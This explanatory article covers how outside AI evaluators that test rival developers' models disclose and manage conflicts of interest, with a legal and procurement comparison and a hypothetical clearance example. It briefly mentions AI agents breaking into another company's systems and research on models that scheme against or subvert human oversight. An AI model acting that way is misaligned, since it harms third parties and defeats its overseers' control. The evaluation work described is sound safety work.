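# Conflict-of-interest disclosure by AI evaluators that serve competing developers

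## Why AI evaluators work for competing developers, and what a conflict of interest is

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or examines the safety practices of the company that built them. Examples include METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce, Irregular and Faculty, which is part of the consulting group Accenture. The developers that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, compete with one another, and several evaluators work for more than one of them. Conflict-of-interest disclosure is an evaluator's public account of the payments and relationships that could have influenced its findings.

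Readers need that account because they can rarely check the findings themselves. An evaluator may have tested an unreleased model, relying on information covered by a confidentiality agreement. The public sees only the conclusion and has to decide whether to trust the people who reached it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that outside evaluators often owe their legitimacy to their independence and lack of conflicts of interest.

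### What evaluators do and what developers give them

In most tests, the evaluator puts a series of questions or scenarios to a model and analyses the responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some tests measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for instance, while others check for bad behaviour such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned. Evaluators also review companies' safety procedures, and red-teaming firms attack a system to find its weak points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of developers, says companies hire outsiders to confirm in-house tests and reasoning, try different methods, or add expertise and staff. The results may appear in the developer's release document, known as a system card, or in a report by the evaluator.

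An engagement is one agreed piece of work, paid or unpaid. The developer mainly contributes access, often to a model that the public has not seen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its newest assessors may see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). The other large contribution is computing, because running a big model thousands of times is expensive. Only some engagements involve fees. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit receives no payment for six weeks' work, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace.

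### Why a small field ends up serving rivals

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies, told NPR that the AI evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Fewer can handle the most advanced models, and because few developers build models at that level, evaluators are likely to work repeatedly for the same ones.

In October 2025, METR published a review of the testing methods behind gpt-oss, an OpenAI model family, and five days later a review of an Anthropic risk report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a single month. Engagements like these overlap, meaning they run for competing developers at the same time, or so close together that information or incentives can carry over.

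Researchers at Apollo Research also make a positive argument for evaluators working with competing developers. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who oversee it. The researchers argue that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that developers do not compete on it as a product feature. An outside group can therefore bring the specialists together and divide their effort among several companies. The researchers add that this only works if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry, because a single cooperative developer would not be enough to sustain it.

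### From informal pilots to desks inside the companies

METR began in 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI after three years as a researcher there. She wanted a neutral outside body to develop evaluations, as she explained in Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Her group, first called ARC Evals, was part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center until December 2023. The group worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic early on.

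Those early engagements were more limited than outsiders assumed. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let METR test several versions of the model but not the final one, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested. METR also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). When some people came to think of METR as an auditor, its staff wrote publicly that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's model, Claude. They described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally expected the findings to inform a release decision.

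When weighing a conflict of interest, it matters whether the evaluator is an auditor, who owes the public its conclusions, or a research partner that has agreed to keep what it learns confidential. A reader who mistakes a research partner for an auditor will expect warnings that the evaluator was never free to give.

The terms on which evaluators work for developers changed in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. In an embedded evaluation, evaluators work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation heads signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an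 open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. By the end of the month the leading developers had signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside review.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that the team had six people and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Its terms were more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access, the phrase Altman had used in September.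 Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

So by late November 2026 METR had agreements for work inside two of the fiercest competitors in the industry.

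### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that could reasonably be expected to sway a judgement, whether or not it does. The definition deliberately does not require bad conduct, because nobody can inspect a researcher's motives, and researchers themselves may not notice that they gave a client the benefit of the doubt. A shareholding or a contract, however, leaves a record. Treating the term as an accusation also undermines disclosure by giving people a reason to keep quiet about their ties.

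Professions classify conflicts of interest in different ways, but a common scheme separates actual, potential and perceived conflicts. A researcher who owns shares in a developer has an actual conflict while she is scoring that developer's model, and a potential one between assignments. Moving her to a team that tests a rival would not remove the conflict, because a poor score for the rival could also raise the value of her shares. If she sold all her shares before joining the evaluator but an old profile still lists her as a shareholder, the conflict is only perceived. Outsiders will still distrust her scores until somebody publishes the facts.

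### The kinds of conflict evaluators face

Most concerns about evaluators' conflicts of interest come from six sources: fees, access, earlier work, shareholdings and personal ties, other business with the developer, and rival clients.

The most familiar conflict of interest is financial. Suppose a red-teaming firm earns half its income from one developer and finds, a week before a launch, that the developer's new model gives dangerous help with biology. Even without a threat, the firm's managers know how much a delay would cost the client and how much losing the client would cost them. Fee dependence, the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer, roughly measures this pressure. The field has not agreed on who else could pay for evaluations. "The problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet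 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

An evaluator that refuses money still depends on developers for access, because only a model's developer can provide it for testing before release. METR, which takes no fees from AI companies, has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. The experience of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, suggests he is at least partly right. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but it got four. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, states that at least 20 are often necessary.

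The incentive is strongest when an evaluator's future access depends on its current work. Anthropic is sorting evaluators into three tiers, with METR at the top. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it needs approval to publish, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that after the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights to publish.

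Transluce is in a similar position. Its six weeks at OpenAI start in early December, and the two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will probably be negotiating for deeper access while it writes up its view of OpenAI's tests. This is not evidence that either group has toned down a finding. As a partial remedy, Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

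Evaluators also face a conflict of interest when they judge work they contributed to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control. The pilot builds on earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. If the team finds a problem that the joint work missed, it will have to report a gap in Apollo's own research. Apollo's role was to test the methods, so its conflict is milder than that of a firm that had designed them. Goodfire may have a more serious conflict, because OpenAI wants Goodfire to help debug training runs and improve alignment, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this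 looked much like contract work. If Goodfire later vouched for the same models, it would be judging its own work.

An engineer who joins an evaluator while still holding stock in a former employer stands to gain if that developer's launch goes smoothly, and Anthropic rules out evaluators that hold its equity. Friendships, marriages and old jobs are harder to rule out. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the group that tested its models. She told Time that she had been among OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so a reader could as easily suspect her of a grudge as of loyalty. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, doubts that the field can avoid such ties, because people with the right expertise will probably have met through work.

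A conflict can also arise when an evaluator has other business with the same developer. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture, through its Faculty unit, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools among businesses. A harsh report from Faculty could damage a relationship that earns money for another part of Accenture, even if nobody at Faculty ever sees that contract. The two companies' press releases did not address this issue, according to NPR.

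The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. They set no threshold for "significant", so it is debatable whether Accenture would qualify. Several signatories work for evaluators such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which stand to gain from a rule that excludes large consultancies. Their position may well be right despite this interest.

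### Rival clients

Serving competitors creates three separate problems, and a safeguard against one may do nothing for the others.

Developers fear leakage most. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. This can happen without anyone stealing a file. A tester who has seen one company's unusual way of training a model will remember it at the next client, and it may influence her questions there without her noticing. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR's embedded team partly because these evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

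An evaluator can also favour a more important client without leaking any secrets. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. LM Arena is not an evaluator under contract, but it also deals with many rival developers. In April 2025, researchers claimed that it had let a few large companies test many private versions of their models before release and drop the weak scores. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models combined had received less than a third, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. They also said that Meta had tested 27 private versions before launching Llama 4.

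LM Arena denied treating anyone unfairly and said its policy on testing before release had been public for some time. The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and some of its authors worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies it discussed, as BetaKit reported in *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*. The counts of private tests and data shares do not depend on who did the counting. But the charge that the imbalance amounted to favouritism is a matter of interpretation, so the authors' ties to Cohere are relevant to judging it.

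Softened comparisons are the least visible of the three. An evaluator that has tested four developers knows which did worst, which the public would like to know and that developer would like to keep private. In its 2026 exercise, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and one public report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This protects the text from the companies, but the evaluator still has a reason to be tactful, because participation was voluntary and each company will decide whether to take part again. An evaluator can give way to that pressure without writing anything false, by discussing the industry as a whole where a ranking would have told the reader more.

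### Why several clients can be better than one

Limiting each evaluator to one developer might ease these problems, but it would make evaluators more dependent on developers for fees and access. An evaluator with a single client would lose all its fees and access if that client left, which gives the client leverage in any dispute over what a report says. An evaluator with four clients can publish an unwelcome finding, lose one of them and carry on. Working with several developers also lets an evaluator compare them. Staff of the AI Security Institute consider baselines essential for interpreting test results, and they use other leading models as one such baseline. Similarly, an evaluator that has seen only one company's safety practices has little to compare them with.

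This protection assumes that clients leave one at a time. If developers in general prefer gentle evaluators, a firm known for harshness could lose all its clients at once, however many it has. Developers can act on that preference because they choose their own evaluators. The open letter calls for each developer to embed several evaluators. This would let the public see where evaluators disagree, but it might also let a developer drop its toughest evaluator and still point to the rest.

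Measures against leakage can remove the benefit of having several clients. Reuters reported that one idea under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, it would push a small non-profit towards a single client for months and make it dependent on that client. METR's arrangement at Anthropic avoids this by separating staff within METR. Clubic notes that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. On the whole, the case for several clients seems stronger, but only for evaluators large enough to staff such a separation.

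### Disclosing, managing and removing a conflict

People often confuse three different responses to a conflict of interest. Disclosing it means telling those who rely on the judgement that it exists. Managing it means limiting its effects, for example through recusal (keeping the affected person off the engagement) or a cooling-off period (a fixed wait before someone moves from one developer's work to another's). Removing it means ending the circumstance that creates it, for example by selling shares, giving up a consulting contract or turning down the evaluation.

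Accenture could state in Faculty's reports that another part of the group sells services built around Anthropic's tools. It could bar the Faculty team from contact with that business and make sure no team member's bonus depends on it. Or it could give up one of the two roles, which is the most expensive option but the only one that would remove the incentive.

Developers' published conditions combine removing, disclosing and limiting conflicts of interest. Anthropic's bar on equity removes a conflict, while OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors have a heading for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. As long as developers alone decide who sees an unreleased model, an evaluator that tests such models can disclose and try to limit its dependence on developers for access, but cannot eliminate it.

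Disclosing a conflict of interest does not on its own remove the incentive, and it leaves readers to check for bias themselves. For example, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving members of the assessors' teams, and a note at the end states that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The note gives readers a reason to check the article's claims about OpenAI. The claim about staff approval holds up, because Transluce's own published terms include that condition. Most readers of an evaluation report have no second document to check it against.

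## Checking for conflicts before accepting an engagement

In a conflict check, also called clearance, an evaluator searches for conflicts of interest and decides how to handle them before it signs a contract. It has the most freedom at this stage because it can still pick different staff, ask an existing client for permission or turn the work down. A few weeks into the engagement, its staff will have seen confidential material and the developer may have planned a launch around the results, so withdrawing would do more harm to both.

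Law firms and US government agencies have long experience of such checks. The procedure below combines their methods and adapts them to AI testing.

### The procedure

1. Record the request under a codename. Rivals would like to know that a developer has a model ready for outside testing, so only the person who runs the check and a deputy should know which company is behind the codename.
2. Identify the developer, its parent company, its major investors and its affiliates (other companies under the same ownership). If the evaluator belongs to a larger group, list that group's companies too.
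3. Search for these names in the client register, which is the evaluator's internal record of its relationships with developers. Search the files on past work and the declarations in which staff list shareholdings and close personal ties. Then run the same search for the developer's main competitors.
4. Classify each match by kind (fees, access, earlier work, shareholdings and personal ties, other business, rival clients) and by severity.
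5. Decide whether to accept the engagement, accept it with safeguards or decline it. Nobody who earns a bonus or commission from the contract should make this decision.
6. Obtain written consent from any client whose interests the new work could harm.
7. Record the decision and the reasons for it, even when the answer is no.
8. Repeat the check when the scope of the work, the team or the ownership of either party changes.

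The search works best if the evaluator already has recent declarations from its staff. Asking them who owns shares in a particular company would reveal the new client. The evaluator can avoid this by asking all staff, at fixed intervals, about their interests in all developers.

The search should include investors because they can connect rival developers. Google, for example, builds its own models and owns a stake in Anthropic. An evaluator that tests Anthropic's models is therefore judging a company partly owned by another possible client.

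The severity of a conflict depends partly on how many people it affects. A shareholding usually affects one person, whom the evaluator can keep off the team. An overlapping engagement affects everyone who has seen the rival's material. Fee dependence affects the whole organisation, including the managers who approve the final report, so changing the team will not remove it. The type of work also matters, because an automated test that yields a pass rate leaves less room for bias than a written opinion on whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

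An evaluator should refuse some requests no matter what safeguards are offered. For example, a developer might make payment depend on the result, or ask for a comparison designed to embarrass another of the evaluator's clients.

### The law firm model

US states adapt their rules for lawyers from the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under *Model Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a concurrent conflict of interest if representing one client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that her duties to someone else or her own interests would materially limit her work for a client.

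A comment to Ohio's version, *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.7*, breaks the analysis into five steps. The lawyer must identify the client or clients, determine whether a conflict exists, decide whether the rule bars the work outright, and judge whether she can represent each affected client competently and diligently. If the work is still permissible, she must consult the affected clients and obtain each one's informed consent, confirmed in writing.

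The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.7* allows a lawyer to represent clients despite a conflict only if four conditions are met. The clients must consent, the lawyer must reasonably believe that she can serve each of them properly, the law must not prohibit the representation, and she may not press one client's claim against another in the same proceeding. Clients therefore cannot waive some conflicts. Law360's *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (2023) describes a Georgia case in which ten people accused of serving as false electors shared a lawyer and each signed a consent form. The article argues that once one client accuses another of a crime, it is hard to see how the same lawyer could diligently represent both.

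Lawyers also apply a strict standard for consent. *Concurrent conflict of interest*, a PastPaperHero study guide for law students, lists what a client needs to know, including the nature of the conflict, how it could affect the work, the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. A client who merely knows about the lawyer's other role has not consented to it, according to *Count on Consent*, seminar material from ICSC, a trade association for retail property.

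Model Rule 1.10 generally imputes one lawyer's conflict to the entire firm, according to PastPaperHero. A law firm therefore searches the records of all its lawyers before taking a case, including those who will not work on it.

The check also has to cover conflicts that nobody could have found at the start. Cameron and Little note in *Conflicts, Waivers Walls* that the Model Rules sometimes make an exception when a conflict is "thrust upon" a lawyer. An evaluator would be in a similar position if one of its clients bought another halfway through a test.

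### The procurement model

The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs purchases by US government agencies, and its subpart 9.5 covers organisational conflicts of interest. The government often hires companies to advise it or assess other companies' products, so its problem is much like that of a reader who relies on an AI evaluator.

Contracting officers must look for conflicts as early as possible and avoid, neutralise or mitigate significant ones before awarding a contract. An officer who intends to refuse a company a contract because of a conflict must first explain why and give it a reasonable chance to reply. If the officer thinks the government should award the contract despite the conflict, she must request a waiver in writing, stating the extent of the conflict, and a senior official must approve it. The request and the decision both go into the contract file. The subpart covers non-profits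 as well as companies, and it lists technical evaluation among the kinds of work in which conflicts are more likely.

A rewrite of the whole regulation has left Subpart 9.5 almost unchanged. In 2025 the FAR Council, which is responsible for the regulation, began posting replacement texts that agencies could adopt before the formal rules changed. Virtually all federal agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025) compares the old and replacement texts line by line and shows that the changes to the rules described here mostly replace "shall" with "must". The Council proposed a new version of Part 9 on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October, and Wiley found no substantive change to the conflict rules in it. The proposal gave no date for a final rule.

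Specialists sort organisational conflicts into three types: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. These labels do not appear in FAR subpart 9.5. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* traces them to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts. In December 2022 Congress ordered the FAR Council to update the definitions, according to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. A proposal in the Federal Register in January 2025 would have defined all three types and moved the rules to Part 3. The overhauled Part 3 does not include these changes, and the Council plans to issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

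The labels are still useful for classifying matches. The middle column below is based on the current text and the proposed definitions quoted in Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*.

| Type | Government contracting | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A bidder holds information that its competitors lack and that would help it win | A tester learns one developer's training method and then works for a rival |
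| Impaired objectivity | A contractor has a financial or other incentive to give advice that is not impartial | An evaluator scores a model whose developer supplies much of its income |
| Biased ground rules | A contractor influences the criteria for a competition in a way that could favour itself | Evaluators help to write the rules on who may act as an evaluator |

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is an example of the conflict in the last row, because some of its signatories' employers would gain from the limits it proposes. The proposed definition covers influence "whether intentionally or not", so an organisation can have this conflict even if its advice is sound.

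### What carries over to AI testing

Evaluators can copy the sequence of steps almost unchanged. They can also copy a rule in subpart 9.5 on confidential information. A contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and to use it only for the purpose for which they supplied it. The contracting officer obtains copies of the agreements and checks that they are properly executed.

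Another rule bars a contractor from evaluating its own offer, or a competitor's, without proper safeguards for objectivity. "Competitor" here means a company that competes with the contractor. An evaluator that builds no models does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could test both without raising the rule's concern about objectivity.

A lawyer's duty of loyalty is also a poor model for evaluators. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7* describes loyalty and independent judgment as essential elements of a lawyer's relationship with a client. An evaluator owes its clients independent judgment and confidentiality, but it cannot promise to advance their interests, because a good evaluation may delay a client's product. If evaluators had to refuse all work adverse to a client, they could publish hardly any critical findings.

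Treating one person's conflict as everyone's would also be too strict as a fixed rule. Most established evaluators have staff who know something confidential about a developer, so they would need new consents for each new client. Evaluators can instead separate their teams, as METR does at Anthropic, if the separation holds in practice. They should still start by assuming that a conflict affects everyone and then show why it does not, because the opposite assumption makes it easy to overlook the managers who supervise both teams.

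Client consent resolves fewer conflicts for an evaluator than for a law firm. When a lawyer has a conflict, the clients bear most of the harm, so it makes sense to let them decide whether to accept the risk. A developer can likewise accept some risk that its secrets will reach a competitor, but it cannot accept the risk of a biased evaluation on the public's behalf. Consent can therefore settle a concern about leaks, while a concern about bias still calls for safeguards, disclosure or refusing the engagement.

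A contracting officer works for the government, which suffers if the advice it buys is biased. AI testing has no equivalent role. A developer also chooses its evaluator, but it may benefit from a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. Until such terms exist, a developer that gets an unwelcome result from one evaluator's conflict check can ask another.

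### Asking for consent without naming the client

Client consent is the hardest part of a law firm's conflict check for an AI evaluator to copy. A lawyer explains the conflict to each affected client, which usually means naming the other client. An evaluator may have signed an agreement that forbids it to reveal that a developer has hired it, or that an unreleased model exists. If developer B asks for a secret test, the evaluator may need consent from developer A, an existing client, but be unable to tell A why.

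The evaluator could ask B for permission to tell A. This is the simplest approach, and it works well when the engagement will soon become public anyway. But B may refuse, because A would learn something about B's schedule.

The evaluator could also tell A only that "another developer" has asked for a test. A could probably guess from the timing that it was B, though in a larger industry leaving out the name might protect B. A description vague enough to prevent guessing would leave A unable to judge the risk.

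A better solution is to settle the question in the evaluator's first contract with developer A, before a rival has made a request that must be kept confidential. The field is small enough for the contract to list the likely rivals by name. A can agree that the evaluator may work for any of them if it uses separate staff, and the evaluator never has to disclose which ones become clients. This consent is less informed than a lawyer would want, because A does not know what the work will be or when it will happen. But A knows who might be involved and what protection to expect, and it can refuse to sign.

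Refusals can leak information too. If an evaluator tells B that it cannot take the work because of a conflict with another engagement, B can infer that a rival is probably testing something. Contracting officers must explain an intended refusal, but an evaluator often has to decline without giving a reason. It should use the same wording when it is too busy, so that developers cannot tell which refusals are due to conflicts. It should record the full reasons internally.

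### A worked example with an invented firm

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 30 staff and an annual income of $12.0m. Developer A pays it $5.4m, developer B $2.4m and developer C $0.6m, so its fee dependence is 45% on A, 20% on B and 5% on C. Grants bring in the remaining $3.6m. Six of its staff are embedded at A when B asks it to test an unreleased model. The test needs four people.

The person who runs the check opens a file under the codename Heron. The client register shows that B is an existing client and that A, its competitor, has an engagement in progress. Staff declarations show that two employees own shares in B and one has a partner who works there. Past files show that the firm ran ordinary tests on B's earlier models but did not help design B's safeguards, so it would not be judging its own advice.

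Of the invented firm's 30 staff, 14 have the skills for this test. The firm removes the people with conflicts:

14 qualified − 6 embedded at A − 2 holding B shares − 1 with a partner at B = 5

The subtraction is correct only if nobody appears in two groups, so the firm works from a list of names rather than totals. It also confirms that none of the remaining five owns shares in A or C, because that would be a conflict.

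Five people are barely enough for a test that needs four. If the fifth person reviews the report, the hypothetical firm has no reserve, and one long illness would leave it short. If B had asked for six people, the firm would have had to decline, postpone the work or hire outsiders, who would need their own conflict checks. The firm might be tempted to borrow someone from the team at A, but she would bring knowledge of A's secrets with her.

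The invented firm then writes its decision:

> **Clearance decision: Heron (invented example)**
>
> We opened this check on 2 March and decided on 5 March, before signing a contract, to accept the engagement with safeguards. Heron already provides 20% of our income. Developer A, a competitor, provides 45%, and six of our staff are embedded there. Two other qualified employees own Heron shares, and a third has a partner who works for Heron. We excluded these nine people, who will have no access to the project files and will not discuss the work with the team. Five qualified people have none of these personal conflicts and no access to A's material. Four of them will run the test and the fifth will review the report. Our contract with A lets us work for the competitors it lists, including Heron, if we use separate staff. A has publicly announced our team there, so we could tell Heron about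 it, and Heron has consented in writing. These measures do not remove our financial dependence on either developer, which our report will disclose. Heron's fee does not depend on the result. The head of research and an outside board member made this decision. The commercial lead supplied the contract details and did not vote. We will repeat the check if anyone joins or leaves the team, if Heron asks for more work, or if the ownership of either developer changes.

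Anyone who can see the accounts could work out from the 20% figure that Heron is B, so the invented firm has to restrict access to this record as tightly as access to the name.

A stricter reader could argue that a firm that gets 45% of its income from A should not test A's competitor at all, because a harsh report on B might please its largest client. The firm could reply that B's fees give it a reason to favor B, but nobody can show that the two pressures cancel out. The written record at least lets a board member or outside reviewer see that the firm considered the problem and what it decided.

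Some evaluators may find this process too slow. SecureBio, for instance, had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, which would have left no time for a week of paperwork. Subpart 9.5 sensibly requires contracting officers to document their judgement formally only when there is a substantive issue. An evaluator could likewise clear a request with no matches in a single line. Most of the work for the invented firm's check happened earlier, when staff completed their declarations and A signed its contract.

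### How the check fails

The simplest mistake is to run the check after signing the contract. By then the invented firm would have promised B four people and a delivery date. If it discovered the two shareholders then, it would have a reason to decide that their holdings were too small to matter, because it had already committed to the work.

A search can also miss affiliates of either the developer or the evaluator. If the invented firm searches only for B's trading name, it will overlook shares in B's parent company or a contract with a subsidiary. A search of Faculty's own clients, for example, would not reveal Accenture's separate deal with Anthropic. According to *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, the January 2025 proposal would have defined conflicts to include those that arise through a company's affiliates.

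Another common weakness is letting the commercial lead decide alone. Her job is to bring in contracts, and she may have spent months winning this one. She also knows the client well, so the invented firm lets her supply facts but gives the vote to two people with less to gain. A small non-profit may have nobody independent to ask, in which case a board member can take part.

A conflict check can go out of date when an employee buys shares in a competing developer or moves in with someone who works there, or when a test of one model becomes a six-month programme. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. Clearance decisions should lapse in the same way, which is only possible if the record lists the assumptions behind them.

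### Which evaluators publish a procedure

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) includes limits on payments and a rule on recusal, but no clearance procedure. It does not specify who checks a new request, which records they search or how Apollo asks for consent. SecureBio's published principles for model assessment cover funding, control by developers and disclosure. They also contain no clearance steps, and refer readers to a separate conflicts of interest policy for details.

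These two documents don't show what METR, Transluce, Irregular or Faculty publish. Apollo and SecureBio may well run careful checks in private, but outsiders have little means of finding out. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. But a clearance procedure contains no client names, so an evaluator could publish one without breaking any of those contracts.

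## Payments, shareholdings and personal ties: setting limits

Evaluators publish more about payment than about how they clear conflicts. Standing limits on money and personal ties also make a conflict check quicker, because the person running it can compare a request with a rule instead of debating it while a client waits.

### What evaluators accept

The main evaluators differ on whether to take developers' money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Apollo Research charges for its work, and SecureBio asks for money only in some cases. The entry for Transluce gives the terms of one engagement, its pilot at OpenAI.

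| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for fair market value | No pay that depends on the outcome; no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate; recusal of anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation |
| METR | None, apart from free use of models | No donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies |
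| SecureBio | Costs only for some engagements, nothing for others | No funding that depends on results; no developer control over its research; disclosure of funding, or the lack of it, in every public report |
| Transluce (OpenAI pilot) | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI approves the embedded staff and may screen them for conflicts |

OpenAI described the same payments from the developer's side in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers all its outside assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and some decline. OpenAI does not name those who declined, so the document does not show whether Irregular, whose assessment of GPT-5 it cites, accepted compensation.

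Apollo, SecureBio and OpenAI all rule out payment that depends on results. This is the easiest limit to agree on, but it protects only the fee for the current engagement. The developer can still award the next contract to another evaluator without giving a reason.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with assessors, which define confidential information to include the terms and conditions of the agreement itself. An evaluator that signed this wording unchanged would need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. Evaluators that promise to disclose their funding, as SecureBio does, therefore have to obtain the right to publish the fee before they sign.

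### Charging fees or refusing them

Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries such as financial auditing, where auditors charge the companies they audit. It treats payment by developers as provisional, until other ways of paying for evaluations look promising.

The best argument for charging developers is that a field funded by gifts could grow only as fast as its donors allowed. Donors can support a few evaluators generously. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but others have found it harder. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.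 Relying on gifts would also mean that charities paid for a service to companies that can easily afford it. A contract price is also easier to measure, cap and disclose than a favour.

The best argument for refusing developers' fees is that an evaluator with no fee to lose has one less reason to please the developer. Good management of the conflict cannot fully achieve this. Refusing also gives the evaluator more control over which questions it studies, since a paying client usually has a say in what it pays for. According to METR's *Why donate?*, independent funding lets the group pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

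But free access to models is also worth money. In *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, Beth Barnes listed it among METR's conflicting incentives. She wrote that several developers let METR use their models for research even when it was not running an evaluation for them.

Free use of a developer's model for the evaluator's own research works like income, because it replaces a bill the evaluator would otherwise pay. This differs from computing that a developer supplies for a test of its own model. If Transluce uses OpenAI's computers to test OpenAI's models, the computing is a cost of the test, and Transluce has nothing left over when the test ends.

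The invented firm from the conflict-check example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a version of the firm refused all developer fees and lived on its $3.6m of grants, while developer A gave it free model use that would have cost $1.2m:

1.2 ÷ (3.6 + 1.2) = 25%

The hypothetical firm could truthfully report that it took no fees, even though A supplied a quarter of its resources. An evaluator that refuses fees should therefore estimate what its free access would cost at the developer's normal prices and publish the figure.

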